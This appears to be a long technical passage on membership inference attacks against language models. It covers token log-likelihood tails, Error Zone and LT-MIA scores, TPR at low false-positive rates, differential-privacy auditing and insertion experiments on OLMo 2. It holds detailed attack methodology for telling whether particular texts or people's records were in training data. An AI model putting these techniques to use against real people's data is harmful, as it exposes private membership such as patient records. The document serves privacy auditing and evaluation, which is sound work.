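| 10th | −1.28 | −1.17 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| 25th | −0.67 | −0.53 | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| 50th | 0.00 | +0.18 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| 75th | +0.67 | +0.92 | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| 90th | +1.28 | +1.59 | +0.31 | +0.11 |

Membership never lowers a token's likelihood in this example, but the last column is negative at the three lower percentiles, and the Error Zone table has the same pattern of signs. The pattern arises because only some tokens receive the extra gain. Those tokens end up disproportionately near the top of the distribution, where the gap exceeds the average of 0.2, so the gap lower down must be smaller than average.

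The density ratio at a change of x is

r(x) = 0.8 + 0.2 · exp(x − 0.5)

The ratio of members to non-members never falls below 0.8 in the left tail, because four-fifths of members' tokens have the same distribution as non-members', but it grows without limit toward the right. A log-scale plot of this example would therefore show a wide gap in the right tail, whereas Chen and colleagues saw one in the left.

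To represent domain-specific words, we now assume that 2% of tokens in each group, roughly the share Chen and colleagues estimate, have large gains instead, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the density ratio before and after this change.

| Change in log-likelihood | Ratio, no shared gains | Ratio, with shared gains |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
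| +2 | 1.70 | 1.68 |
| +3 | 3.24 | 2.44 |
| +4 | 7.42 | 1.23 |
| +5 | 18.80 | 1.01 |

Nearly all tokens with a change of +5 are now domain-specific words in both groups, so the ratio there falls almost to 1. The left tail stays the same, with changes of −3 still about a fifth rarer in members. The quantile gaps at the 10th and 90th percentiles also barely change, at 0.11 and 0.32. Someone comparing those two percentiles would place the gap on the right, but on a log-scale plot the curves meet at the right end and stay apart at the left. At the 99th percentile the quantile gap disappears too, so the right tail can show a large gap or none, depending on how far out one looks.

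The example differs from Chen and colleagues' plot in the right tail. Changes of around +3 are still more than twice as common in members as in non-members in the example, whereas Chen and colleagues describe the right tails as almost overlapping. In their data, either membership must have added less to each token or the shared gains must have begun at lower values.

The example also shows that a left-tail gap can appear simply because some tokens that would have been in the left tail have moved right, like tokens everywhere else in the distribution. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that training on a text protects its tokens when the model lowers the probability of other words. It can account for a modest gap, though perhaps not for their finding that the lowest window in a text was nearly as informative as the count of all windows.

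### What happens when extreme changes are capped

If extreme gains are mostly shared, capping them should improve an attack. *JUMP* provides a direct test of this on LLaDA, because it reports results for its attack on the same hard tokens with and without the cap of 0.41 nats.

| Attack on LLaDA, averaged over six kinds of text | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tokens, no cap | 0.817 | 23.2% | 10.0% |
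| Hard tokens, capped | 0.902 | 46.6% | 23.2% |
| Random tokens | 0.817 | 20.7% | 8.9% |

Capping doubled the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate. The choice of tokens mattered about as much, since random tokens with a cap gave a similar result to hard tokens without one. Picking the rarest words, by their frequency in a general web corpus, raised the AUC only to 0.824. The informative tokens are therefore those that are hard to predict in context, not just unusual words.

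The cap limits the size of losses as well as gains but keeps their direction, so a fall of 3 nats counts the same as a fall of 0.5. The improvement suggests that how often tokens rise or fall is more informative than the size of the largest changes in either tail. This also fits the results of Jawad and colleagues, whose test does not use the size of each change.

### Which way the evidence points

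The density ratio measures how strongly a token's change supports membership. Multiplying the odds of membership before seeing the token by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. In the example with shared gains, if a text is equally likely to be a member or a non-member beforehand, a token with a change of +3 raises the probability of membership from 50% to 71%. A change of −3 instead lowers it to 45%, and a change of +5 leaves it at almost exactly 50%.

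This helps interpret Chen and colleagues' statement that the strongest membership signals occur at tokens where the fine-tuned model does worse than the base model. Their plot shows *fewer* large falls in log-likelihood for members than for non-members. A large fall is therefore evidence against membership, and having few of them is evidence for it. An attacker sees only the actual fall, not how much further the token's log-likelihood might have fallen without training on the text.

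The Error Zone quantiles show both kinds of evidence once the difference in means is added back. By interpolation, about 26% of members' tokens gained more than 0.49 nats, compared with 10% of non-members' tokens. About 10% of members' tokens fell by more than 0.32 nats, compared with 21% of non-members'. Gains this large are therefore 2.6 times as common in members, and drops this large are 2.1 times as common in non-members. By this measure, both tails are informative, the right somewhat more than the left.

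The attacks in both studies use both tails, even though the studies place the gap in opposite ones. A text can get a high Error Zone score through large gains or small losses, and having few falls also raises a text's score under WBC, the window-based attack.

If tokens were independent and we knew both distributions exactly, the best score would sum the log density ratio over every token in the text. Each token would count for or against membership according to how informative its change was, so there would be no need to pick a tail. In practice, the distributions vary with the model and the data, and neighbouring tokens affect one another.

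### Learning from all the tokens at once

Another option is to train a classifier to recognise which token patterns indicate membership. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, called LT-MIA. Anyone who fine-tunes a model knows which texts went into it, so they can produce as many labelled examples as they like. The researchers fine-tuned ten transformer models on each of three collections of text, giving 30 combinations and 540,000 labelled texts.

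LT-MIA records 154 numbers for every token, including the token's loss under the fine-tuned and base models, the difference between the two losses, the token's rank in each model's predictions, and the scores and ranks of the most and least likely alternatives. A small transformer with fewer than 500,000 parameters processes the whole sequence and estimates whether the text is a member.

The researchers then tested it on seven transformers and four datasets not used in its training. They also tried three models with other architectures, which either do without standard transformer attention or combine a limited form of it with other methods. The table gives average AUCs.

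| Score | Held-out transformers | Mamba | RWKV | RecurrentGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.622 | 0.867 | 0.786 | 0.860 |
| Mean change | 0.760 | 0.892 | 0.915 | 0.800 |
| Error Zone | 0.887 | 0.931 | 0.971 | 0.915 |
| LT-MIA | 0.908 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.936 |

LT-MIA had the highest average for every architecture, but its lead over the Error Zone score was small. The lead was larger at a 1% false positive rate, where LT-MIA found 37.5% of members on the held-out transformers and the Error Zone score found 23.0%. LT-MIA also worked on Python code, although it was trained only on ordinary prose. Its average AUC on code was 0.865 across the held-out transformers and the other architectures.

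The classifier had higher AUCs on Mamba and the other two models, but loss alone also did much better on them. This suggests that fine-tuning left a stronger trace in these models, so the higher AUCs do not mean that the classifier suits them better. Ilić and colleagues had fully fine-tuned all three but used LoRA for some of the transformers. LoRA is not the main explanation, because restricting the comparison to fully fine-tuned transformers of 2 to 7 billion parameters only slightly reduced the difference in AUC.

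The classifier's success doesn't show which tail carries more information, because the researchers measured the importance of its inputs only in broad groups and did not test large gains and large losses separately. Shuffling the inputs that compare the two models lowered the AUC on transformers by 0.390, compared with 0.259 for inputs from the fine-tuned model alone and 0.185 for inputs from the base model alone.

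They tested whether it helps to treat tokens differently. A classifier that averaged the 154 numbers over the text had an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.925 for the transformer. A simple network that received every token's numbers in order reached only 0.877, so knowing the positions was not enough to match the transformer. The most likely reason for the transformer's advantage is that it can give some tokens more weight than others depending on the rest of the text. A fixed percentile cannot do this because it selects tokens only by the size of their change.

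Hand-made scores can also fail in ways that an average AUC doesn't show. On WikiText with GPT-2, the Error Zone score had an AUC of 0.971 in the new experiments but found only 5.8% of members at 1% FPR. The earlier study had reported 66.3% for the same model and source of text. The new experiments used half the learning rate, and their test set had only about 500 non-members, so five or six with unusually high scores were enough to sharply reduce the share of members found. LT-MIA found 63.2% of members on the same texts, but on WikiText with Pythia-6.9B its AUC was 0.796, well below the Error Zone score's 0.911.

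Results from one model and dataset may not hold for others. When the classifier was trained on 18,000 texts from a single model-dataset combination, its AUC was 0.998 on other texts from that combination but only 0.796 on new models and datasets. Training it on the same number of texts spread over all 30 combinations raised the AUC on the new models and datasets to 0.860. A rule based on the 10th or 90th percentile of one published distribution has the same problem, because the most informative percentile can change with the model, the fine-tuning data and the choice of tokens.

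## From statistical significance to privacy risk: the measures and their arithmetic

A gap between members and non-members can be real and still too small to identify anyone. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if membership made no difference. It depends on the number of texts as well as the size of the gap, so with enough texts even a trivial gap produces a tiny p-value.

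Suppose each text has one score, such as its mean log-likelihood change, and the scores have the same spread in both groups. The effect size d, known as Cohen's d, is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation. With n texts in each group, the test statistic for the difference is

z = d · √(n/2)

For an effect size of 0.05 and 10,000 texts per group, z is about 3.5 and the p-value about 0.0004, which is highly significant. But if the scores are normally distributed, the AUC is only 0.514, and a threshold that flags 1% of non-members flags 1.1% of members. A million texts per group would raise z to 35 without changing the AUC or the share of members flagged. Conversely, with an effect size of 1 and five texts per group, z is only 1.6, which isn't significant, although the AUC would be 0.76.

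### What the KS statistic measures

In membership inference, the vertical distance between the two cumulative distributions at any threshold is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The KS statistic is the largest such distance, so it is the best difference that any single threshold can achieve, as *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) explains. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) also describes the statistic as 1 minus the overlap between the two distributions.

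For an effect size of 0.05 and normal scores, the KS statistic is about 0.020. The distributions overlap by 98%, and the best threshold flags 51% of members and 49% of non-members. With 10,000 texts per group, even this gap is statistically significant at the 5% level, because the KS statistic only has to exceed 1.358 · √(2/10,000) = 0.019. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) also distinguishes effect size from significance. The AUC and the KS distance measure the size of an effect, while the KS test multiplies the distance by the square root of the sample size.

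A large KS statistic can also mislead, because the best threshold may have a high false-positive rate. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran Yeom and colleagues' loss test on a classifier of shopping records. The best threshold gave a difference of 62 percentage points between the true-positive and false-positive rates, but wrongly flagged 37% of non-members.

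### Counting texts, not tokens

Token-level comparisons make significance even easier to reach, because they involve millions of values. Those values are not independent, because tokens in one text share a topic and an author, and each prediction depends on the tokens before it. If fine-tuning taught the model a phrase, the log-likelihoods of several neighbouring tokens rise together.

If two tokens from the same text have an average correlation of ρ, and each text has m tokens, the variance of the overall mean is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

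1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With 512 tokens per text and a correlation of just 0.02, the factor is 11.2. The 5.12 million tokens in 10,000 texts estimate the mean only as precisely as 456,000 independent tokens would, and the true standard error is more than three times the naive one.

The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole texts. One draws texts at random with replacement from each group, keeps all the tokens of every text drawn, and recalculates the gap. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. Ilić and colleagues resampled whole sequences 1,000 times in this way for their AUCs after each epoch. If many texts come from the same author or email thread, resampling whole authors or threads is safer.

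This interval reflects variation from the choice of texts but not from the training run. Another run with a different random seed might produce a different gap, and measuring that variation requires training more models.

### How noisy a quantile gap is

Tail gaps need more data than gaps in the middle of a distribution. For n independent values, the standard error of the quantile q at fraction p is approximately

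SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) / f(q)

where f(q) is the density at the quantile. The density matters because, where values are sparse, the estimate moves a long way if a few values change. For normal data, the standard error is 1.25/√n standard deviations at the median and 3.73/√n at the 1st percentile, about three times as large.

The table applies this to two groups of 10,000 values. We assume that membership shifts the whole distribution by 0.05 standard deviations, so the true gap is the same at every percentile.

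| Percentile | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.018 | 2.8 |
| 10th or 90th | 0.024 | 2.1 |
| 1st or 99th | 0.053 | 0.9 |
| 0.1th or 99.9th | 0.133 | 0.4 |

The gap is clearly significant at the median and undetectable at the 1st percentile, so someone testing both could easily conclude that the tails are unaffected. Log-likelihood changes have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, so estimates of extreme percentiles will usually be even noisier. Estimating f(q) is difficult in a sparse tail, but resampling texts makes it unnecessary.

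Noise also produces false gaps. If a researcher tests 20 independent gaps at the 5% level when membership has no effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Quantiles of the same data are correlated, which lowers this figure but leaves it well above 5%. A researcher who reports only the largest gap therefore needs to correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 gaps is tested at the 0.25% level. Another option is to choose the percentile using half of the texts and test the gap at that percentile on the other half.

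### From effect size to detection rate

If scores are normal with equal spread, the effect size determines every other measure. Set the non-members' mean to 0, the members' mean to d and both standard deviations to 1. The score of a random member minus that of a random non-member is then normal with mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

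Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For the detection rate, note that 1% of non-members score above 2.326, so a threshold there has a 1% false-positive rate. The share of members above it is

TPR at 1% FPR = Φ(d − 2.326)

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, 3.090 replaces 2.326.

| Effect size | AUC | KS | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.514 | 0.020 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
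| 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.080 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.197 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.383 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.683 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.866 | 75% | 46% |

Social scientists often call an effect size of 0.5 medium, but here an attack with that effect size identifies only one member in 30 at a 1% false-positive rate. These formulas give a rough sense of scale but are unreliable as predictions, because the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the highest non-member scores, where real data are least likely to follow a normal distribution.

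The next table compares predictions from the AUC with measured results. All rows are for the Error Zone score of Ilić and colleagues except one, which is for the mean log-likelihood change in the same study.

| Data and model | Score | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR, predicted | TPR at 1% FPR, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, Qwen3-14B | Error Zone | 0.721 | 7% | 6.5% |
| PubMed, DeepSeek-8B | Error Zone | 0.952 | 51% | 46.4% |
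| AG News, Llama-2 | Error Zone | 0.961 | 57% | 46.7% |
| XSum, GPT-2 | Mean change | 0.961 | 57% | 14.7% |
| Enron emails, DeepSeek-8B | Error Zone | 0.886 | 27% | 3.3% |
| Enron emails, Qwen3-14B | Error Zone | 0.871 | 23% | 3.4% |

On PubMed, the detection rates predicted from AUC are close to the measured rates. On Enron emails with Qwen, the AUC predicts that the test would find about 23% of members, but it found 3.4%. Two scores with the same AUC of 0.961 had very different detection rates. The prediction can also be too low. Jawad and colleagues' hard-token test had an AUC of 0.866 for LLaMA on Clinicalnotes, which predicts a detection rate of 22%, but it found 42.5% of members.

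The threshold explains the Enron result. With 10,000 non-members, a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold just below the 100 highest-scoring ones. A small group of unusual non-members can therefore push the threshold above most members' scores, even if the other 9,900 non-members score low.

An invented example shows how strong this effect is. Normal scores with an effect size of 1.7 give an AUC of 0.885 and a detection rate of 27%. If 2% of texts in each group instead score around 3.5 because of some oddity unrelated to whether the model trained on them, the AUC falls only to 0.872, but the threshold rises from 2.3 to 3.5 and the detection rate drops to 4.3%. Those figures are close to the ones measured on Enron.

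Ilić and colleagues tried four models on Enron, and the detection rate was below 4% for all of them, which suggests that the data matter more here than the model. A plausible cause is that some held-out emails forward or quote training emails, so part of their text was in the training data. Ilić and colleagues did not report which Enron emails scored highest.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, also fine-tuned on Enron emails and guarded against such overlap. When they used real emails as test texts, they kept only those whose first 60 tokens differed by at least ten edits from every 60-token sequence in the training set.

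They also used an effect size that starts from the measured error rates:

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, μ equals the effect size d at every threshold, so comparing μ across thresholds is a quick way to check whether the normal formulas apply. For Qwen on Enron, the AUC corresponds to a d of 1.6, but μ at a 1% false-positive rate is only 0.5.

Mitchell and colleagues report the largest μ over all thresholds that leave at least 30 texts on each side, which tends to overstate μ slightly. They also call values below 1.35 insignificant. That cutoff seems too high, because under the normal formulas a μ of 1.35 corresponds to an AUC of 0.83 and to finding 16% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

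### How often a flagged text is really a member

Even an accurate detection rate does not say how far to trust a positive result. For that one needs the precision, the share of flagged texts that are members. Jayaraman and colleagues write it as

precision = TPR / (TPR + γ · FPR), with γ = (1 − p)/p

where p is the share of members among the candidates and γ is the number of non-members per member. They give the example of an epidemic, in which the training set holds the patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members are everyone else in the city. If there are 100 non-members per member, an attack with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% is right about only half of the people it flags.

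Equivalently, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR. The table gives the precision for four cases, the first from the normal formulas and the rest from Ilić and colleagues' Error Zone results.

| Case | TPR | FPR | Half are members | 10% are members | 1% are members | 0.1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size 0.05 | 1.1% | 1% | 53% | 11% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
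| Enron, Qwen3-14B | 3.4% | 1% | 77% | 27% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| XSum, GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1% | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7.6% |
| XSum, GPT-2, stricter threshold | 33.1% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% | 77% | 25% |

The last two rows describe the same attack at two thresholds. When members are rare, the stricter threshold finds fewer of them but makes each accusation far more likely to be correct. Researchers usually test equal numbers of members and non-members, which corresponds to the most favourable column. The columns on the right roughly describe an attacker who searches a large set of candidates. An attacker who already has good reason to suspect that a particular record was used may start near even odds, so a much weaker test can be enough.

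Carlini and colleagues give a different argument for reporting true-positive rates at low false-positive rates. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first reliably violates the privacy of a few people, while the second is practically useless. They recommend plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate on logarithmic scales, which makes the first attack's success visible.

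Risk does vary between records, although their hypothetical is extreme. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, estimated each record's probability of membership in image, location and purchase data, and found that exposure differed widely within the same training set. An average can therefore hide a few records that are easy to identify as members.

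Measuring very low false-positive rates requires large test sets. With 10,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% is ten false positives, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 1,000 non-members, the same rate is one false positive.

### A lower bound on epsilon

Differential privacy connects these error rates to a formal guarantee. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. One possible outcome is that an attack flags the record as a member, so every attack must satisfy

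TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, no attack can find more than 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If ε is 8, the guarantee permits an attack that finds more than 99.9% of members at the same false-positive rate. Models with such a large ε may still resist attacks in practice, but the guarantee does not ensure it.

Read in reverse, the inequality turns a successful attack into evidence about ε:

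ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this to test a published training method whose developers claimed ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits, and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. They classed the image as a member whenever a model's loss on it was below 2.64.

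The attack flagged the image in 4,922 of the models trained on it and in 174 of the others, giving rates of 4.922% and 0.174%. The claimed guarantee would have allowed a true-positive rate of at most 0.22%. Putting the measured rates into the formula gives ε ≥ 3.34, but both rates have sampling error. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution. With near certainty, the true-positive rate was above 4.491% and the false-positive rate below 0.274%, so

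ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) = 2.79

This refuted the claim, and the researchers traced the error to a bug that made the added noise too small.

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) adds a second bound for attacks that are better at ruling records out. This bound replaces the true-positive rate with the true-negative rate and the false-positive rate with the false-negative rate, and the audit reports whichever bound is larger.

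Tramèr and colleagues' calculation relies on conditions that most fine-tuning experiments do not meet. Their 200,000 scores came from separate training runs, so the binomial distribution applied. For GPT-2 on XSum, dividing 82.6% by 1% and taking the natural logarithm gives 4.4, but this is not a valid lower bound on ε with a known confidence level, because all of the scores come from one model and may be correlated.

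*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) avoids this problem. The auditor flips a coin for each of many test records to decide whether to include it, trains once, and guesses which records were included. The statistical bound depends on the coin flips and does not require the scores to be independent. If the included records were not chosen at random, members and non-members may differ for other reasons, and *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes corrections for that case.

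Auditors must also fix the threshold before looking at the scores that go into the bound. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs on separate models, which they then discarded. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that in many other audits, researchers tried several thresholds on the same data and reported the best result. This is the same mistake as picking the largest quantile gap. In their reanalysis of earlier audits, the uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller.

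Possible corrections include Bonferroni's and choosing the threshold on held-out scores. Dorseuil and colleagues also consider an inequality that covers all thresholds at once, but it adds the same margin at each one, about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence with 10,000 independent scores. That margin hardly matters at a false-positive rate of 50%, but it more than doubles a rate of 1%.

The sample size limits how large an ε an audit can demonstrate. If an attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models of each kind, the 95% lower bound on ε is 5.6, because the true false-positive rate could still be slightly above zero. With 10,000 of each, the bound is 7.9. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) shows that this limit grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, and that for weak attacks the correction for sampling error can reduce the bound to zero.

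A low bound does not prove that a model is private, since a better attack might raise it. Song and Mittal tested a defence that had cut one attack's accuracy on hospital records to 50.3%, almost exactly chance. Their simpler attacks reached 74.2% on the same defended model.

### Pooling many texts

As with tokens, averaging scores over m independent texts that are all members or all non-members increases the effect size from d to d · √m. The same square root appears in differential privacy, where Jayaraman and colleagues cite a theorem that the privacy losses of repeated Gaussian mechanisms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

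For an effect size of 0.05 per text, pooling gives the results below. The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.001 between the scores of any two texts in the collection.

| Texts pooled | AUC, independent | TPR at 1% FPR, independent | AUC, correlated | TPR at 1% FPR, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.514 | 1.1% | 0.514 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.638 | 3.4% | 0.632 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.868 | 23% | 0.786 | 11% |
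| 10,000 | above 0.999 | 99.6% | 0.857 | 21% |

A significance test on 10,000 members is in effect a membership test for the whole collection. A publisher can use it to check whether a model trained on its archive, but it doesn't show whether anyone can detect a single patient's record.

Even a tiny correlation ρ between texts limits the pooled effect size to d/√ρ, which is 1.6 in this example, however many texts one adds. Texts from one source are likely to be somewhat correlated because they share topics and style.

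Pooling also magnifies other differences. If the suspected texts score 0.05 standard deviations higher than the comparison texts only because they are written in a plainer style, that difference also grows with √m. Wu and Cao warn that such irrelevant differences can produce false positives in tests that compare whole datasets.

One person's texts can form a collection too. An attack with an effect size of 0.2 finds 1.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If an employee's 100 emails were either all in the training data or all left out, and their scores are independent, pooling the scores raises the effect size to 2 and the detection rate to 37% at the same false-positive rate. A company that fine-tunes a model on its email should therefore measure the risk per person as well as per message.

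### Judging a reported gap

These checks are best done in order, because a failure at an early step can make the later figures meaningless.

1. Find out how the researchers chose the non-members. If a classifier that sees only the texts can separate the groups, the gap may have nothing to do with training.
2. Identify what each data point is, and check that the confidence interval comes from resampling whole texts, or whole authors if each contributed many.
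3. Look at the size of the gap before the p-value. If the report highlights one percentile or threshold, check whether the researchers chose it in advance or corrected for the choice.
4. Look for a measured true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower, along with the number of non-members behind it. Do not infer it from the AUC.
5. Calculate the precision for a realistic share of members among the texts an attacker would test.
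6. Decide whose privacy is at stake. If one person contributed many texts, repeat steps 4 and 5 for the pooled score.
7. Ask what a correct guess would reveal. Membership in a set of HIV patients' records is sensitive in itself, while membership in a set of news articles rarely is, and neither shows that anyone could extract the text.
8. If the gap is small, ask whether a stronger attack might find a larger one before concluding that the model is safe.

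## One exposure in OLMo 2: a certain effect that identifies few documents

The best-controlled measurement of the gap between members and non-members probably comes from mid-training, not from fine-tuning on a small dataset. Mid-training is a short stage after the main phase of pretraining, in which the developer switches to better data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated this stage for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), and added their own documents to the training data.

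This setting differs a lot from fine-tuning. According to AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*, the model had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and mid-training added 50 billion more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the learning rate falls steadily to zero during this stage. Most of the inserted documents appeared once, and together the insertions made up 0.135% of the tokens. In Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, the model trained only on 10,000 texts, three times each. The effect sizes therefore don't apply to fine-tuning, but the method does, and so do the reasons why a consistent average gain can fail to identify single documents.

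### A coin flip and a twin model

Banaei and colleagues assembled 7,814 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair came from the same domain and were about equally hard for the model to predict before mid-training. The researchers flipped a coin to choose which one to insert and held out the other, so membership could not depend on the text.

The reference model was also unusually good. AI2's *OLMo* repository lists three mid-training runs of the 1B model on the same data in different random orders. Banaei and colleagues copied the order of one run exactly and swapped in their documents at chosen places. AI2's own model from that run served as the counterfactual, showing what would have happened without the insertions.

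For each document d, they calculated

τ(d) = mean log-likelihood per token with the insertions − mean log-likelihood per token without them

The membership effect in a pair is τ for the inserted document minus τ for its held-out partner. This second subtraction removes any gain the two documents share, such as a general improvement on arXiv papers.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents. In each pair, the inserted document appeared once, and a search for long verbatim overlaps found no sign that the model had seen either document before. The documents are arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts.

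### A clear average and a weak test

One exposure raised a document's log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0212 to 0.0229. The standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, which gives an effect size for matched pairs (d_z) of 0.71. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

Chance cannot explain this. If insertion had no effect, each pair's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so flipping the signs at random shows how much the mean would vary by chance. The standard deviation of the mean under these flips is √(Σ difference²)/n, or about 0.00055 nats, and the observed mean is 40 times as large.

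The same measurement does poorly as a test for single documents. Ranking documents by τ gave an AUC of 0.767, and using a single threshold for all domains identified 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If 5% of the documents tested were members, only 17% of the flagged documents would be members. That figure would fall to 0.8% if members made up 0.2% of the documents tested, which is close to the share of training slots that the insertions filled.

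Over a document of 1,000 tokens, the membership effect of 0.0221 nats per token adds up to 22 nats, which makes the whole text about 4 billion times as probable. Per token, however, the effect is smaller than the ordinary variation among held-out documents, which also became more likely, by an average of 0.0243 nats per token with a standard deviation of 0.0286. Insertion raised likelihoods a little across the whole population and did not produce a separate group of strongly affected documents that a threshold could pick out.

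The detection rate is also low because held-out arXiv papers had the highest scores among non-members and so set the threshold for every domain. With normally distributed scores, an AUC of 0.767 would correspond to finding about 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, not 3.8%.

### Thirteen pairs are enough for a collection

For a collection of documents, the same scores are strong evidence. At the 5% significance level, a test on 13 matched pairs would detect the effect four times out of five (80% power). When Banaei and colleagues drew 13 pairs at random from their data, the test detected the effect in 81% of draws.

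They also compared the mean score of several random members with that of as many random non-members, ignoring the pairing. The AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of 10 and 0.990 for groups of 20. Both group results fit the square-root rule with an effect size of about 0.73 per document. The single-document AUC would imply an effect size of 1.03, so applying the rule to that figure would have overestimated the AUC for groups. This is probably because a few extreme documents affect a mean more than a ranking.

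Comparing 13 pairs is not a general way to prove that a model trained on someone's archive, because the test needs held-out documents from the same domain. A larger collection does not make up for poor held-out documents. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted with held-out Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

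### What improves detection

Three changes raised the detection rate for single documents. One was to allow for the noise in each document's own tokens. The standardized score is

mean change per token ÷ (s/√T_eff)

where s is the standard deviation of the changes across the document's tokens. T_eff is the number of tokens, reduced to allow for correlation between neighbours, and was about three-quarters of the actual number in the typical document. Suppose a post and a paper both gain 0.05 nats per token, with s equal to 0.3. If T_eff is 150 for the post and 6,000 for the paper, the scores are 2.0 and 12.9, because a gain of that size could easily be token noise in the post but not in the paper.

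Standardizing raised the share of members found from 3.8% to 8.8% at a 1% false-positive rate, and from 0.19% to 2.94% at a 0.1% rate. The AUC hardly changed. Nearly all of the gain came from long documents, and 399 of the 427 members found were arXiv papers. The standardized score can't be read as a standard test statistic. The usual cutoff of 2.33, which should flag 1% of non-members, flagged 48% of them because the insertions had also raised the likelihood of non-members.

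Setting a separate threshold for each domain helped more. At a 1% false-positive rate within every domain, the plain mean change identified 16.5% of members and the standardized score identified 31.4%. To set these thresholds, an attacker would need to know each document's domain and have suitable non-members from that domain.

The table shows how these results depend on the reference model. All detection rates are at a 1% false-positive rate.

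| Reference model | AUC, mean change | TPR, mean change | TPR, standardized | TPR by domain, mean change | TPR by domain, standardized | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 16.5% | 31.4% | 13 |
| AI2 run with another data order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 20.2% | 14 |
| Model before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 87 |

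The AI2 run with a different order kept 92% of the counterfactual's AUC advantage over chance, and Banaei and colleagues conclude that the random order is not what stops an attacker. That holds on average, but with a separate threshold for each domain, the mean change identified only half as many members as it did with the exact counterfactual. The run also used the official data mixture, so it is better than most attackers could produce.

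The model before mid-training is the closest equivalent to the base model in fine-tuning, but it was a weak reference here. Subtracting its log-likelihoods leaves the effects of everything else the model learned from 50 billion tokens, and these effects vary between documents. Fine-tuning on a small dataset causes far fewer other changes, which may be why the base model often works better as a reference there.

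The third improvement combines the reference with Min-K%, the average log-likelihood of a text's least likely tokens. On its own, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527, hardly better than chance. Subtracting the counterfactual model's Min-K% score from the score of the model with the insertions raised the AUC to 0.816, the highest in the study, with a detection rate of 5.0%. Min-K% alone mostly measures a text's difficulty, which hardly differed within a pair, while the subtraction isolates the change on the hard tokens. Ran and colleagues found that the subtraction also helped with fine-tuned models.

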